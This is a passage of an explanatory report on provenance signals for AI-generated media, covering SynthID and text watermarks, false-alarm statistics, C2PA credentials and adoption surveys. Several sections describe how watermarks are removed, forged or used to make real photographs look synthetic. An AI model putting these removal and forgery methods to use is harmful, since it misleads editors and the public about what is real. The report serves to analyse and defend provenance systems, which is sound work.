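The tiny probability is correct only if the bits behave like independent, fair coin tosses, and Gowal and colleagues point out that they usually don't. They recommend testing the detector on real unmarked pictures instead, and calculating:

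> p = (1 + number of unmarked test pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unmarked test pictures)

If a picture scores higher than each of 999 unmarked test pictures, p is 1 in 1,000, the lowest value possible with that many test pictures. A company that wants to demonstrate a false-alarm rate of one in a million therefore needs about a million unmarked test pictures, and they have to resemble the pictures people will check. Comparing the score with those of marked test pictures in a similar way lets the detector decline to answer when the score doesn't clearly fit either group.

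### SynthID for images

SynthID is the most widely used watermark for which Google has published detailed test results. One neural network adds the mark to a finished picture, and another checks for it. The first network works regardless of how the picture was made, so Google can use it with all its image models and offer it to other companies. The mark can also carry a short message, which can distinguish one company's pictures from another's.

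Gowal and colleagues tested a version for partner companies, which hides 136 bits, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as cropping, rotating, compressing and adding a filter, and set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

| Edits applied | SynthID: marked pictures detected | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Varying strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
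| Strongest settings | 99.72% | 83.37% |

In the hardest test, which combined several edits at their strongest settings, SynthID still detected 98.06% of the watermarks. Google ran these tests on its own product, and they cover ordinary editing, not deliberate attacks. Some pictures, including black-and-white photographs and logos with few colours, are harder to mark invisibly, and the paper suggests leaving some of them unmarked.

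Google announced SynthID in August 2023. PPC Land reports that it had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025, and over 100 billion images and videos plus 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. Google's count had passed 180 billion by October 2026 (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). OpenAI started adding SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

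Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It covers four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*), and Apple's models are due to follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). The detector can miss a picture from any other company's generator, even if the picture carries that company's own mark.

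### Biasing the choice of words

A text watermark has to affect which words the model chooses, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several tokens often fit about equally well. *Watermarks in the Sand*, by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), describes a well-known scheme that uses this freedom. Before each token, a rule based on a secret key picks a random set of "green" tokens from the model's vocabulary, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose one of them. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector with the key can work out which tokens were green at each step and count how many appear in the text.

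Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. About half the tokens in ordinary writing will then be green by chance, while in marked text the share might be 65%. An ordinary passage of 200 tokens would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A marked passage of that length would have about 130, more than four standard deviations higher. At 50 tokens, a marked passage would have 32 or 33 green tokens compared with 25 in ordinary writing, a difference of only about two standard deviations. About 2% of human-written passages of that length would have as many green tokens by chance.

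Factual and technical text is harder to watermark because the model has less choice of words. After "the capital of France is", only one continuation is right, whether or not it is on the green list. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody can watermark the answer to a question that has a single correct answer in a fixed format.

Rewriting weakens the mark because the new words are green only by chance. In many schemes, the green set also depends on the preceding word, so changing one word can weaken the evidence from the next. If someone changes a random quarter of the words, about 56% of the words are unchanged and follow an unchanged word (0.75 × 0.75). If the green set depends on the four preceding words, about 24% of the words are unchanged and follow four unchanged words (0.75⁵).

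Google extended SynthID to text in May 2024. The text version runs a tournament among candidate tokens, in which the key helps decide the winners. In October 2026, OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires AI companies to make generated text identifiable by machines. OpenAI tested it with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

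OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID for text, but gave no figures for the comparison. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says that text watermarking still has "significant limitations". According to the United Nations University, Anthropic warns that the mark in text from its model Claude may not survive heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation. The university also says that the EU's code of practice on marking leaves out passages of fewer than 200 tokens.

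### How many flags are right?

The share of flags that are right depends on how many of the checked files carry the mark, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% doesn't mean that 99.9% of flags are right.

The proportion of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many of the images it checks are marked. A detector might catch 95% of marked images and wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked ones. If 20% of a million images are marked, it correctly flags 190,000 and wrongly flags 800, so 99.6% of its flags are right. If only 1% are marked, the same detector correctly flags 9,500 and wrongly flags 990, so about 91% are right.

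A text detector with a 1% false-alarm rate does much worse when marked text is rare:

| Share of files that are marked | Flags that are right, 0.1% false alarms | Flags that are right, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 90.6% | 49.0% |

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A flag from the image detector raises the odds that a file is marked 950-fold (95% ÷ 0.1%), while a flag from the text detector raises them only 95-fold. Catching every marked image would increase the first figure only to 1,000, but cutting false alarms to a tenth would increase it to 9,500. For anyone who plans to act on a flag, the false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the detection rates that companies tend to advertise.

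A teacher who runs 1,000 honest essays through a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will get about ten false flags. Zhang and colleagues warn that professors who routinely check for cheating would need a very low false-alarm rate to avoid accusing innocent students. OpenAI has limited its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of both missed watermarks and false alarms. Jia and colleagues argue that how strong the evidence must be depends on its use, and that a score strong enough to send a file for review may be far too weak for a public accusation.

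### Can a watermark resist every attack?

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. A weak watermark has to resist only certain changes, such as cropping a picture or replacing a few words. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

- **The attacker can judge quality.** Given a request and two answers, the attacker can tell whether one is at least as good as the other.
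- **The attacker can move between good answers.** The attacker can make random small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which watermark the company uses, and can use weaker models than the one that wrote the watermarked answer.

An enormous number of good essays could explain why rivers flood. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of them, because otherwise it would also flag many essays that people wrote. An attacker can start with a watermarked essay and make random changes, rejecting any that make it worse. After enough changes, the essay no longer depends on the original, and none of the changes depended on the watermark's secret key. The final essay is therefore no more likely to set off the detector than an unmarked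 one. If the detector's false-alarm rate is 1%, the attack works about 99% of the time.

The paper's main theorem guarantees only about half that success rate, because it assumes the attacker can move freely only among answers of roughly median quality or better. An extended version, which also requires free movement among lower-quality answers, guarantees close to 99%.

The assumption about judging quality is easy to accept, since checking an essay is usually easier than writing one, and it becomes safer as AI models improve. The assumption about moving between good answers is more doubtful, because good answers might fall into separate groups that small changes can't connect. Zhang and colleagues reply that watermarking needs many good answers to choose from, so the assumption should hold wherever a watermark is possible. That is plausible for essays and pictures, but having many good answers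 doesn't guarantee a path between them. The theorem also doesn't establish how many steps an attack needs in practice, so a company may still be able to make removal slow and expensive.

The theorem requires the new answer to be as good as the old one but not to say the same thing. An attacker who wants any convincing picture of a flooded street can therefore accept a different street, but one who needs to keep a particular picture or an exact quotation has less freedom. The theorem does not settle whether a watermark can resist an attacker who must stay close to the original. Weak watermarks also remain possible, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI text out of training data, make cheating on assignments less convenient, and trace exact copies.

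### Removing marks in practice

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues' attack removed all five watermarks they tried it on, three for text and two for images. For the green-token scheme, the average score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, just below a common threshold for detection. The researchers asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to compare the altered versions with the marked originals on a scale from −1 (the original is much better) to +1 (the altered version is much better). The averages ranged from −0.07 to −0.09 for text and from −0.09 to −0.14 for images, which suggests a slight loss of quality.

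Later attacks have done at least as well. Young and colleagues cite 2025 research that achieved near-perfect removal from images and speech with minimal loss of quality. They also cite a finding that editing a picture with a generative model can break marks designed to withstand conventional distortions. Some people who ask an AI tool to change a picture's background may therefore remove its mark without meaning to. For text, the United Nations University describes a 2025 technique that removes most of the mark left by some schemes while keeping the meaning intact.

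An attack's success rate against one watermark may not hold for another, and SynthID's designers trained it to resist some attacks of this type. Gowal and colleagues aim to make large-scale attacks too expensive for outsiders, but they don't expect to stop a determined attacker who has full access to the system. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to defeat even the best current marks, and say it isn't technically feasible to comply with laws that require marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove."

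### Forged marks

Removing a watermark makes a detector miss marked content, but forging one makes the detector's positive results less reliable. Suppose a photograph shows the bridge still standing. Someone who wants the public to believe it collapsed could add an AI company's watermark to the photograph, then cite the detector's result as evidence that the image is synthetic. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack because it makes authentic content look synthetic. It can also leave a valid camera signature and an AI watermark on the same picture.

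A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary photographs doesn't account for forged watermarks. Suppose forgers add marks to another 0.9% of the unmarked pictures in a collection. The share of originally unmarked pictures that set off the detector rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 950 to about 95. Forgers are also more likely to choose a picture that matters, so a flag on a disputed news photograph may be weaker evidence than the same flag on an everyday snapshot.

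Gowal and colleagues describe two defences. SynthID's designers made the mark depend on the picture, so an attacker can't easily copy it from one picture to another. A company can also keep fingerprints of everything its models generate, and accept a mark only if the picture matches one of them. That would stop the forger at the bridge, whose photograph didn't come from the company's model. But storing fingerprints costs money, and accidental matches become more common as the database grows, so the company may have to delete old fingerprints.

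The same risk applies to text. In a study of ways to mark AI text, the European Commission (2026) judges reliability partly by how hard a mark is to learn and forge.

### Should everyone have a detector?

A public detector lets anyone check a suspicious picture, but attackers can use it too. Someone trying to remove a watermark can keep altering and testing the picture until the detector no longer finds the mark, and a forger can do the same with an unmarked picture until the detector reports one. With enough results, an attacker may be able to build a rough copy of the detector and practise on that.

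For this reason, Young and colleagues recommend that companies add protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before releasing a detector. Google bars bulk queries to its public detector, which slows attacks, though a patient attacker might need only one successful forgery.

Companies also can't repair marks that are already in circulation. Google can update its detector, but the detector must still recognise the marks in pictures that people saved years ago. If attackers learn to forge the old mark, Google has to choose between accepting some forgeries and no longer recognising genuine old marks.

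Keeping the detector private reduces these risks but leaves everyone else relying on the company's word.

A digital signature hidden inside the content could avoid part of this conflict. Checking a signature doesn't require the secret key, so the company could publish the whole detector without letting anyone else sign in its name. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2023 scheme that hides such a signature in text, and Gowal and colleagues list publicly checkable marks among their aims for images.

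A watermark has little room for a signature, though. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, nearly four times as long as the message in the SynthID version that Google tested. A signature also fails if a single bit is wrong. In the tests, the detector read 99.59% of bits correctly after everyday edits. If errors were independent and equally likely for every bit, all 512 would be read correctly only about 12% of the time. Error-correcting codes can fix these errors, but they take up more space.

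A hidden signature doesn't prevent removal, and an attacker can easily confirm the removal with a public detector. Resisting forgery also conflicts with surviving edits. Suppose an AI model writes "the bridge has not collapsed" in a longer report, and someone deletes "not". If the signature covers the exact text, the deletion breaks it, but so would correcting a comma. If the mark survives small edits, it can still be evidence that the model wrote the report, but not that the report is unaltered, and readers may blame the model for a false sentence it never wrote.

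### Reading a positive result

A positive result means that a system holding the watermark's key probably produced or altered some of the content, but detectors raise false alarms and people forge marks. As with a signed claim that a model made a picture, the reader also has to trust that the key holder marks only what its AI has worked on.

A watermark may cover only part of a file. Google's *SynthID Detector*, which introduced an earlier version of the detector in May 2025, says the tool highlights the parts of an image or recording most likely to carry the mark. According to PPC Land, Google's Gemini app can report that a video has a mark in its soundtrack from the 10-second point to the 20-second point but none in its pictures. That could mean that someone cloned a politician's voice, or that an editor added a few seconds of AI music to a genuine interview.

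"Altered" also covers a wide range. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says people can check whether Google's AI generated or edited a file. Suppose the photographer's picture of the flooded street is slightly blurred, and an editor sharpens it with an AI tool that adds a watermark. The detector may flag the whole frame because the tool recalculated every pixel, even though the street was flooded as shown. It could give the same result for an image of a fictional flood generated from a one-line request. The correct AI-made diagram of bridge scour could also carry the watermark.

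The highlighted areas can show an editor where to look, but they can't distinguish a photo of a real flood that AI sharpened from an image of a flood that AI invented. To tell which it is, the editor needs the photographer's unsharpened original or a witness who was there.

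## What follows when a signal is missing or two signals disagree?

An editor who checks a picture will often find neither a credential nor a watermark. Young and colleagues expect most files to lack both until C2PA is more common. The editor's conclusion should depend on how often real and fake pictures each arrive without a signal.

### Why a file may have no credential

- Nobody signed it. The camera may not support signing, or the picture may be older than the standard.
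- A platform or program dropped it. Uploading a picture, converting it or taking a screenshot can lose the credential without anyone intending to.
- Someone removed it on purpose. A forger may want to hide that an AI tool made the picture, and a witness may want to hide which phone took it.
- It came from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The user controls the software and can leave out the signature and the watermark.

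WITNESS's *Tomorrow's great digital divide* (2025) predicts, for reasons like these, that a significant portion of online content will never have traceable provenance.

A missing watermark is just as ambiguous. According to *Content provenance*, OpenAI's instructions for its checking tool, a "not detected" result doesn't rule out that an OpenAI model made the picture. The model may have been an older one, or editing may have weakened the watermark.

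### When absence is evidence

Suppose an editor thinks there is a 10% chance that a picture is fake, meaning AI made it and somebody is presenting it as a photograph. Among 1,000 such pictures, 100 would be fake and 900 real. The editor then finds that the picture has no credential.

If an editor receives 900 real pictures and 100 fakes, and 5% of the real pictures and 20% of the fakes still carry credentials, then 855 real pictures and 80 fakes have none. The chance that a picture without a credential is fake is therefore 80 in 935, or about 8.6%, slightly lower than the 10% chance for the whole set. This could happen while popular image generators sign their output automatically and most cameras don't, because a missing credential then rules out the fakes that still carry an AI label.

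If 90% of 900 real pictures and none of 100 fakes carry credentials, 90 real pictures and all 100 fakes lack them. The chance that a picture is fake therefore rises from 10% to 100 in 190, or about 53%, when it has no credentials.

The calculation is the same in both cases:

> odds of a fake after = odds before × (share of fakes without a credential ÷ share of real pictures without one)

The fraction is 0.84 when few real pictures carry credentials (80% ÷ 95%) and 10 when most do (100% ÷ 10%). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule, that a manifest is evidence when present and "silent when absent". This rule is exactly right only when the fraction is 1, but it is a good approximation when credentials are rare, because a change from 10% to 8.6% would hardly affect an editor's decision.

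Small changes to the assumptions can weaken the inference from absence considerably:

| Real pictures with a credential | Fakes with a credential | Chance that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 53% |
| 90% | 20% | 47% |
| 45% | 0% | 17% |

The last row shows what happens if photographers sign 90% of real pictures but platforms then remove half the credentials. The row above it allows for fakes with credentials. The forged Nikon and Pixel pictures show that such fakes are possible.

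The same reasoning applies to watermarks. If a detector covers the generators behind half of all fakes and finds 95% of their marks, a negative result lowers the probability that an item is fake from 10% to about 5.5%. The drop is much smaller if the likely forger would choose an open-weight model.

### People who cannot or dare not sign

The 53% figure is an average over everyone who takes pictures. If a woman photographs the flooded street with an old phone that can't sign anything, none of her pictures will have a credential, whether real or fake, so a missing credential is no evidence about whether this one is fake. An editor who knows about her phone should keep the chance of a fake at 10%. An editor who applies the average will think her picture is more likely fake than real, only because of the phone she owns.

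WITNESS fears that this will happen to journalists who lack the right tools, and that courts could dismiss evidence of human rights violations because it has no cryptographic record. The standard's own harm assessment (C2PA, 2024) also warns that an "implied falsehood" could attach to media without credentials and discredit legitimate sources. It rates this risk as high for severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and disproportionate impact on vulnerable groups. It gives the same ratings to the risk that the public will trust large media organisations that can afford the tools more than small publishers and citizen journalists who can't.

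Even people with suitable cameras may be unable to sign their pictures or have their signatures recognised. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reports that one camera maker planned to offer signing on certain models only to selected media outlets, which would need a separate licence. It also quotes an electoral researcher who described signing pictures on an election observation mission. The mission's certificates weren't on the accepted list, so viewers would have seen a warning about "unknown" origin, which the researcher thought would confuse people and cause distrust. Signing could therefore have made the observers look less reliable than if they had published unsigned photographs.

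Others could sign but have good reasons not to. In July 2026, WITNESS launched a report on how credentials could help someone identify and control the people who make content. Its summary, *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), lists journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers among those most at risk. The metadata, certificates and statements of identity that make credentials useful also create this risk. A government could also require signers by law to include their names. If platforms then favoured signed content, a witness to police violence would have to choose between reaching an audience and staying safe.

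WITNESS concludes that people should not automatically discredit content without verifiable provenance. If most real pictures had credentials, a reader who knew nothing about a source would still be right to become more suspicious when they were missing. That suspicion is compatible with WITNESS's conclusion if the reader investigates before rejecting the picture. When a woman sends in a street photo that has no credentials, a newsroom can ask her what phone she used and whether anyone else photographed the street. A platform that ranks millions of posts by whether they have credentials can't ask these questions, so it would penalise her along with the forgers.

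A missing signature is much stronger evidence against content's claimed origin when the supposed source signs everything it publishes. If a news agency has signed every picture on its own website for years, an unsigned one there should worry its editors. An unsigned copy on social media is less suspicious, because the platform may have removed the signature.

### When a credential and a watermark contradict each other

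Software checks credentials and watermarks independently. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that a picture can pass both checks even when the two signals indicate opposite origins. The paper calls this an Integrity Clash.

They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight model, after switching off its built-in watermark, as any user can. They then added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark, which hides 256 bits, and treated a picture as marked if more than three-quarters of those bits matched.

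Next, they signed copies of each picture with two different manifests. The accurate manifest recorded that an AI model had created the picture. The misleading one recorded only that someone had edited it in a program called PhotoEditor, and left out the field that discloses AI origin. The researchers say the C2PA specification permits this omission.

All 500 misleading manifests were valid, and the detector still read 99.9% of the watermark's bits correctly on average. The researchers also uploaded one picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but with the misleading manifest it described the picture as edited by a person and didn't mention AI.

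The researchers propose comparing the two results and flagging any picture that has an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. They tested this on seven sets of 500 files. One set had neither signal, one had only the watermark, and one had the watermark and a manifest that disclosed the use of AI. The other four had the watermark and a manifest that didn't mention AI, and in three of these the researchers had first compressed the pictures, cropped them or imitated a screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 files correctly, including the 2,000 with conflicting signals.

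That result has a narrow scope. Every picture in the test was AI-generated, so the test included no signed photographs from real cameras. The check sorted files by which signals they carried, not by whether the scenes they showed were real. The researchers also chose the watermark and had its detector. Someone checking an unfamiliar picture would need a detector for every watermark it might contain.

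The researchers signed the manifests with certificates they had issued to themselves. The experiment showed that a manifest can omit AI origin and still pass the integrity checks. But the Verify site displayed an unrecognised-issuer warning, so in C2PA's terms the credentials were valid but not trusted. The experiment doesn't show that a certified product would sign such a manifest, or that readers would see it without a warning.

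The researchers argue that a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning. They suggest that someone could open a watermarked AI picture in Adobe Photoshop, edit it lightly and export it with a credential that records only the edit. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because the specification doesn't require editing software to look for watermarks. A careful reader might still notice that the credential begins with an edit and doesn't record where the picture came from.

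A forger can also avoid the joint check by removing the watermark, which leaves nothing to contradict the misleading manifest. Nemecek and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than a conflict between the two signals.

### Which signal should an editor believe?

Nemecek and colleagues call a picture with contradictory signals an "authenticated fake", which assumes that the watermark is right. In their experiment it was, but other histories can produce the same combination:

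| Credential | AI watermark | Some possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | Yes | An AI picture with its origin left out, a real photograph that someone sharpened with AI, or a forged watermark |
| Valid, says AI was used | Yes | A wholly AI-made picture, or a real photograph with a small AI edit |
| Valid, doesn't mention AI | No | A real photograph, or an AI picture without a detectable mark |
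| None | Yes | An AI picture that lost its credential, or a forged watermark |

Likelihood ratios can help an editor weigh the two signals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a picture came from a particular company's generator, and that otherwise it is a real photograph. The detector finds the company's watermark, which multiplies the odds that the generator made it by 950, as in the earlier example. But the picture also has a camera's credential, which is 20 times as common on real photographs as on the generator's pictures. If the two signals fail independently, the odds become about 5.3 to 1 (1/9 × 950 ÷ 20), so there is an 84% chance that the generator made the picture.

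If forged marks are as common as in the earlier example, the watermark multiplies the odds by only about 95, and the chance falls to about 35%. So the same contradiction can favour either explanation, depending on how common forged marks are. Jia and colleagues also warn that signals that seem independent may fail together when someone regenerates a picture with AI. Multiplying the signals' ratios would then give a misleadingly precise answer.

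### Sixty combinations

Young and colleagues studied a system in which the signals support one another. An AI company generates and signs each picture in its own data centre and keeps a copy of the manifest. It also watermarks the picture with a hidden identification number and stores a fingerprint of it. If someone removes the manifest from the file, a checking tool can use the watermark or the fingerprint to find the stored copy.

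There are three possible results for the manifest, five for the watermark and five for the fingerprint. The researchers list 60 combinations that attacks and errors could produce. In 20 of them, the tool can be highly confident that the file is the one the company signed and that nobody has changed the company's statements about it. These 20 reduce to two situations:

- The attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file. This accounts for 16 combinations.
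- The attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does. This accounts for the other four.

In the remaining 40, the confidence is low or the tool can't determine the picture's provenance. A fingerprint match never gives high confidence by itself, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

Both high-confidence situations require the file to match a hash exactly. The watermark can therefore restore high confidence for a picture that has lost only its manifest, but not for one that a platform has compressed, because compression changes the hash.

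The system can also miss the contradiction that Nemecek and colleagues created. Once the attached manifest passes, the tool doesn't need to check the watermark. The 60 combinations don't include a valid attached manifest with a watermark that leads to a different manifest, though a re-signed AI picture could produce that combination. Young and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive, and this case looks worth adding.

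### Making a real photograph look fake

Reversal attacks make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real, and they don't always need a forged watermark. Young and colleagues describe a much easier method, in which an attacker opens a real photograph in an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change. The tool correctly records that it used AI and adds its watermark. A checker that reads only the watermark then labels the photograph as AI-generated or AI-modified.

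Someone who wanted people to believe that a bridge had collapsed could discredit a real photograph of it standing by asking an AI tool to erase a plastic bag from the riverbank, then posting the result and inviting everyone to check its provenance. The provenance label would be accurate, since AI did alter the picture, but many viewers would conclude that AI had invented the bridge. A politician who had neglected the bridge could dismiss genuine pictures of damage to it in a similar way, which is an example of the liar's dividend.

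An attacker can discredit a real photograph without altering it. Young and colleagues describe someone who gives such a photograph to an AI model and asks for a similar one. A detector correctly identifies the new picture as synthetic, and the attacker presents that result as evidence against the original.

One proposal is to show viewers which part of the picture changed, along with a small copy of the original. Anyone could then see that the tool had removed a bag and left the bridge unchanged. This works only if the editing tool records where the change was made and platforms preserve that record. A journalist might check a picture that closely, but few people will while scrolling.

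A photographer who signed and time-stamped the original has a further defence, because she can show that it existed before the edited version. Young and colleagues propose a shared database where photographers could store their manifests for this purpose. The database would help the news agency more than the woman with the old phone, who has no signed original.

### How much should a checking tool show?

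Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results, because weak ones are easy to misread. Forensic investigators would have access to the rest, which they can combine with other evidence.

A recent dispute supports their caution. In October 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The politicians could have been mistaken, since some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without telling the user. Even then, a label that covers both a touch-up and an invented scene could unfairly damage someone's reputation within hours.

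But hiding weaker results can also deprive readers of useful information, because a result can fall short of high confidence and still be strong evidence of AI origin. For example, a watermark may still be readable after a platform compresses an AI picture. If that result had a likelihood ratio of 950, it would raise the probability of AI origin from 10% to about 99%, but a reader whose tool withheld it would still be at 10%.

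A reader who sees a blank result also can't tell whether the tool found nothing or withheld what it found, and may treat the blank as evidence that the picture is fake, or that it is real. Hiding uncertain results could also conceal contradictions, since a tool might display a valid credential and hide a watermark that conflicts with it. Jia and colleagues recommend showing such disagreements instead of combining everything into one score.

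Young and colleagues recognise part of this problem, saying that companies must choose between showing fewer, more reliable results and more, less reliable ones. They suggest that if credentials become common and people start to distrust pictures without them, tools might also report when they can't establish provenance. Their example is someone who films an atrocity without access to a signing device.

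Their advice makes most sense for a small label in a social media feed, where there is no room to explain a doubtful result. It suits a dedicated checking tool less well, because someone who opens one has already decided to investigate. The developer version of OpenAI's tool is more open, reporting the credential and the SynthID watermark separately with no overall verdict. When Nemecek and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no deployed system that evaluated both signals together, and OpenAI's tool leaves that comparison to whoever uses it.

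A tool could make that comparison without deciding which signal is right. For the flood photograph, it might report: "The agency's credential records a crop and doesn't mention AI. A watermark suggests that an AI tool made or altered part of this picture." An editor could then ask the photographer about any use of AI.

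## What has happened where provenance tools are in use?

An editor can compare a credential with a watermark only if a camera or software added both and every service that handled the file preserved them. By late 2026, many cameras, editing programs and AI generators were writing provenance records, but few of the pictures that people checked still had one. Some broadcasters have kept a picture or video signed from camera to publication. There is much less evidence that signing has stopped anyone from believing a fake.

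### Which products write credentials?

Membership figures are a poor guide to how many organisations use credentials. In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications" of them. *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (Wondrasek, 2026), a market review on a software company's website, gives the same number for organisations that had joined the Content Authenticity Initiative by late 2025. Wondrasek points out that joining is only a commitment. A news site, for example, can join long before it starts signing pictures.

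C2PA's public list of conforming products is more informative. The certification scheme behind it is new. It opened quietly in June 2025, before the full launch that the Content Authenticity Initiative announced in *Raising the bar for trust*. Given the weaknesses that Golaszewski and colleagues found in the scheme, a listing shows only that C2PA accepted the product, though Wondrasek treats it as proof of independent testing.

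The table below draws on Wondrasek's March 2026 review and a later report by the Japanese technology writer Nobuyoshi Kodera, *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (2026), which covers broadcasting.

| Stage | What works | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo by default | Samsung's Galaxy S25 signs only pictures that AI made or edited |
| Still cameras | Sony, Canon, Leica, Fujifilm and Panasonic sell models that can sign | Most add no trusted timestamp, and Nikon had not restored its service by early 2026 |
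| Video cameras | Sony's PXW-Z300 was the first camcorder to sign, in 2025, and other Sony models followed | Much news footage comes from other equipment |
| Editing | Adobe Premiere reads and writes credentials | The specialised programs that newsrooms use to cut video do not |
| Web delivery | Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, can keep credentials when it resizes a picture | The website's owner has to switch this on |
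| Social media | LinkedIn displays an icon that opens a summary of the credential | Uploading often removes the credential itself |

Wondrasek writes that Cloudflare's decision brought C2PA to around 20% of the web's infrastructure. That is the share of the web that could keep credentials if every site owner chose to. It doesn't measure how many pictures have credentials.

AI companies do not all use the same type of provenance record. OpenAI and Google use C2PA manifests. Meta AI adds to each picture an unsigned entry in an older metadata format from the IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. Labeling can also vary within one company. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora in 2025, the app added a credential and a visible logo to each clip. The version for software developers added neither, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*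 (2025).

### How many pictures have a credential?

The Japanese company Uravation runs an online tool that checks whether AI made a picture. In November, Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%* (2026) reported the company's count of 31,734 checks, in which 5.8% of the images had C2PA credentials and 87.3% had no record of AI generation, capture or editing. Users chose which pictures to check, presumably because they doubted them, so the figures may not hold for the web as a whole.

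The tool also scores how artificial a picture looks. Among images whose own records showed AI involvement, only 39.9% scored 70 or higher, the tool's threshold for likely AI generation. For the other 60% or so, the record revealed AI use that the appearance score would have missed. Some of these low scores may have been reasonable, though, because a small edit to a real photograph can also produce a record of AI use.

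Provenance data also seems to be rare in news pictures. Wondrasek cites an estimate from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that fewer than 1% of published news images and videos include C2PA data. When so few pictures carry credentials, a missing credential is almost no evidence about whether a picture is real, as the earlier calculations showed.

### Do AI image generators mark their output?

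Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators. Ten belonged to companies that had built their own models, thirty were websites and phone apps that mostly ran other companies' models, and ten were open models that people could try on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each generator, asking for "a PhD student" and for an obvious deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused, they asked for a fake photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht.

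They then read each file's metadata, ran C2PA's checking tool and two watermark detectors, and searched the companies' documentation. They found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, the 38% that people often quote as the share with adequate watermarking. But five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures, so only 14 of the 50, or 28%, marked them consistently. Twelve of the 19 used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both.

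The 38% could also be too low. The researchers had detectors for only two kinds of watermark, so a company that used another kind and didn't mention it would have counted as having none.

Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Most of the smaller services that named their model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both developers had put watermarking code in some of their models, but the researchers could not find the mark in many of the services that ran them. A watermark added by a model's developer can evidently be lost before the picture reaches a user, even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

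Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems could add one, but only four (8%) always did. In the other five, users could remove the label by unticking a box or paying. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that many customers want pictures with no sign of AI, which gives the companies a commercial reason to allow this.

The study predates the European Union's marking rules, and large companies such as OpenAI have done more since then. It is therefore a baseline for judging the law's effect, not a description of the market in late 2026.

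### What do platforms do with the marks?

Most people see AI images in social media feeds, so whether they see the provenance record depends largely on the platform. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that its credential named OpenAI and mentioned generative AI, and posted it on eight platforms using their default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube labeled the video, and viewers had to click to open the description to see the label, "Altered or synthetic content".

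The removal of credentials in all eight cases suggests that the platforms' ordinary processing deletes them, but a single clip can't establish how often labelling fails. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all sat on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published the results of a larger test. Over three weeks it made 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool. The companies that responded didn't dispute the findings and said labelling would improve.

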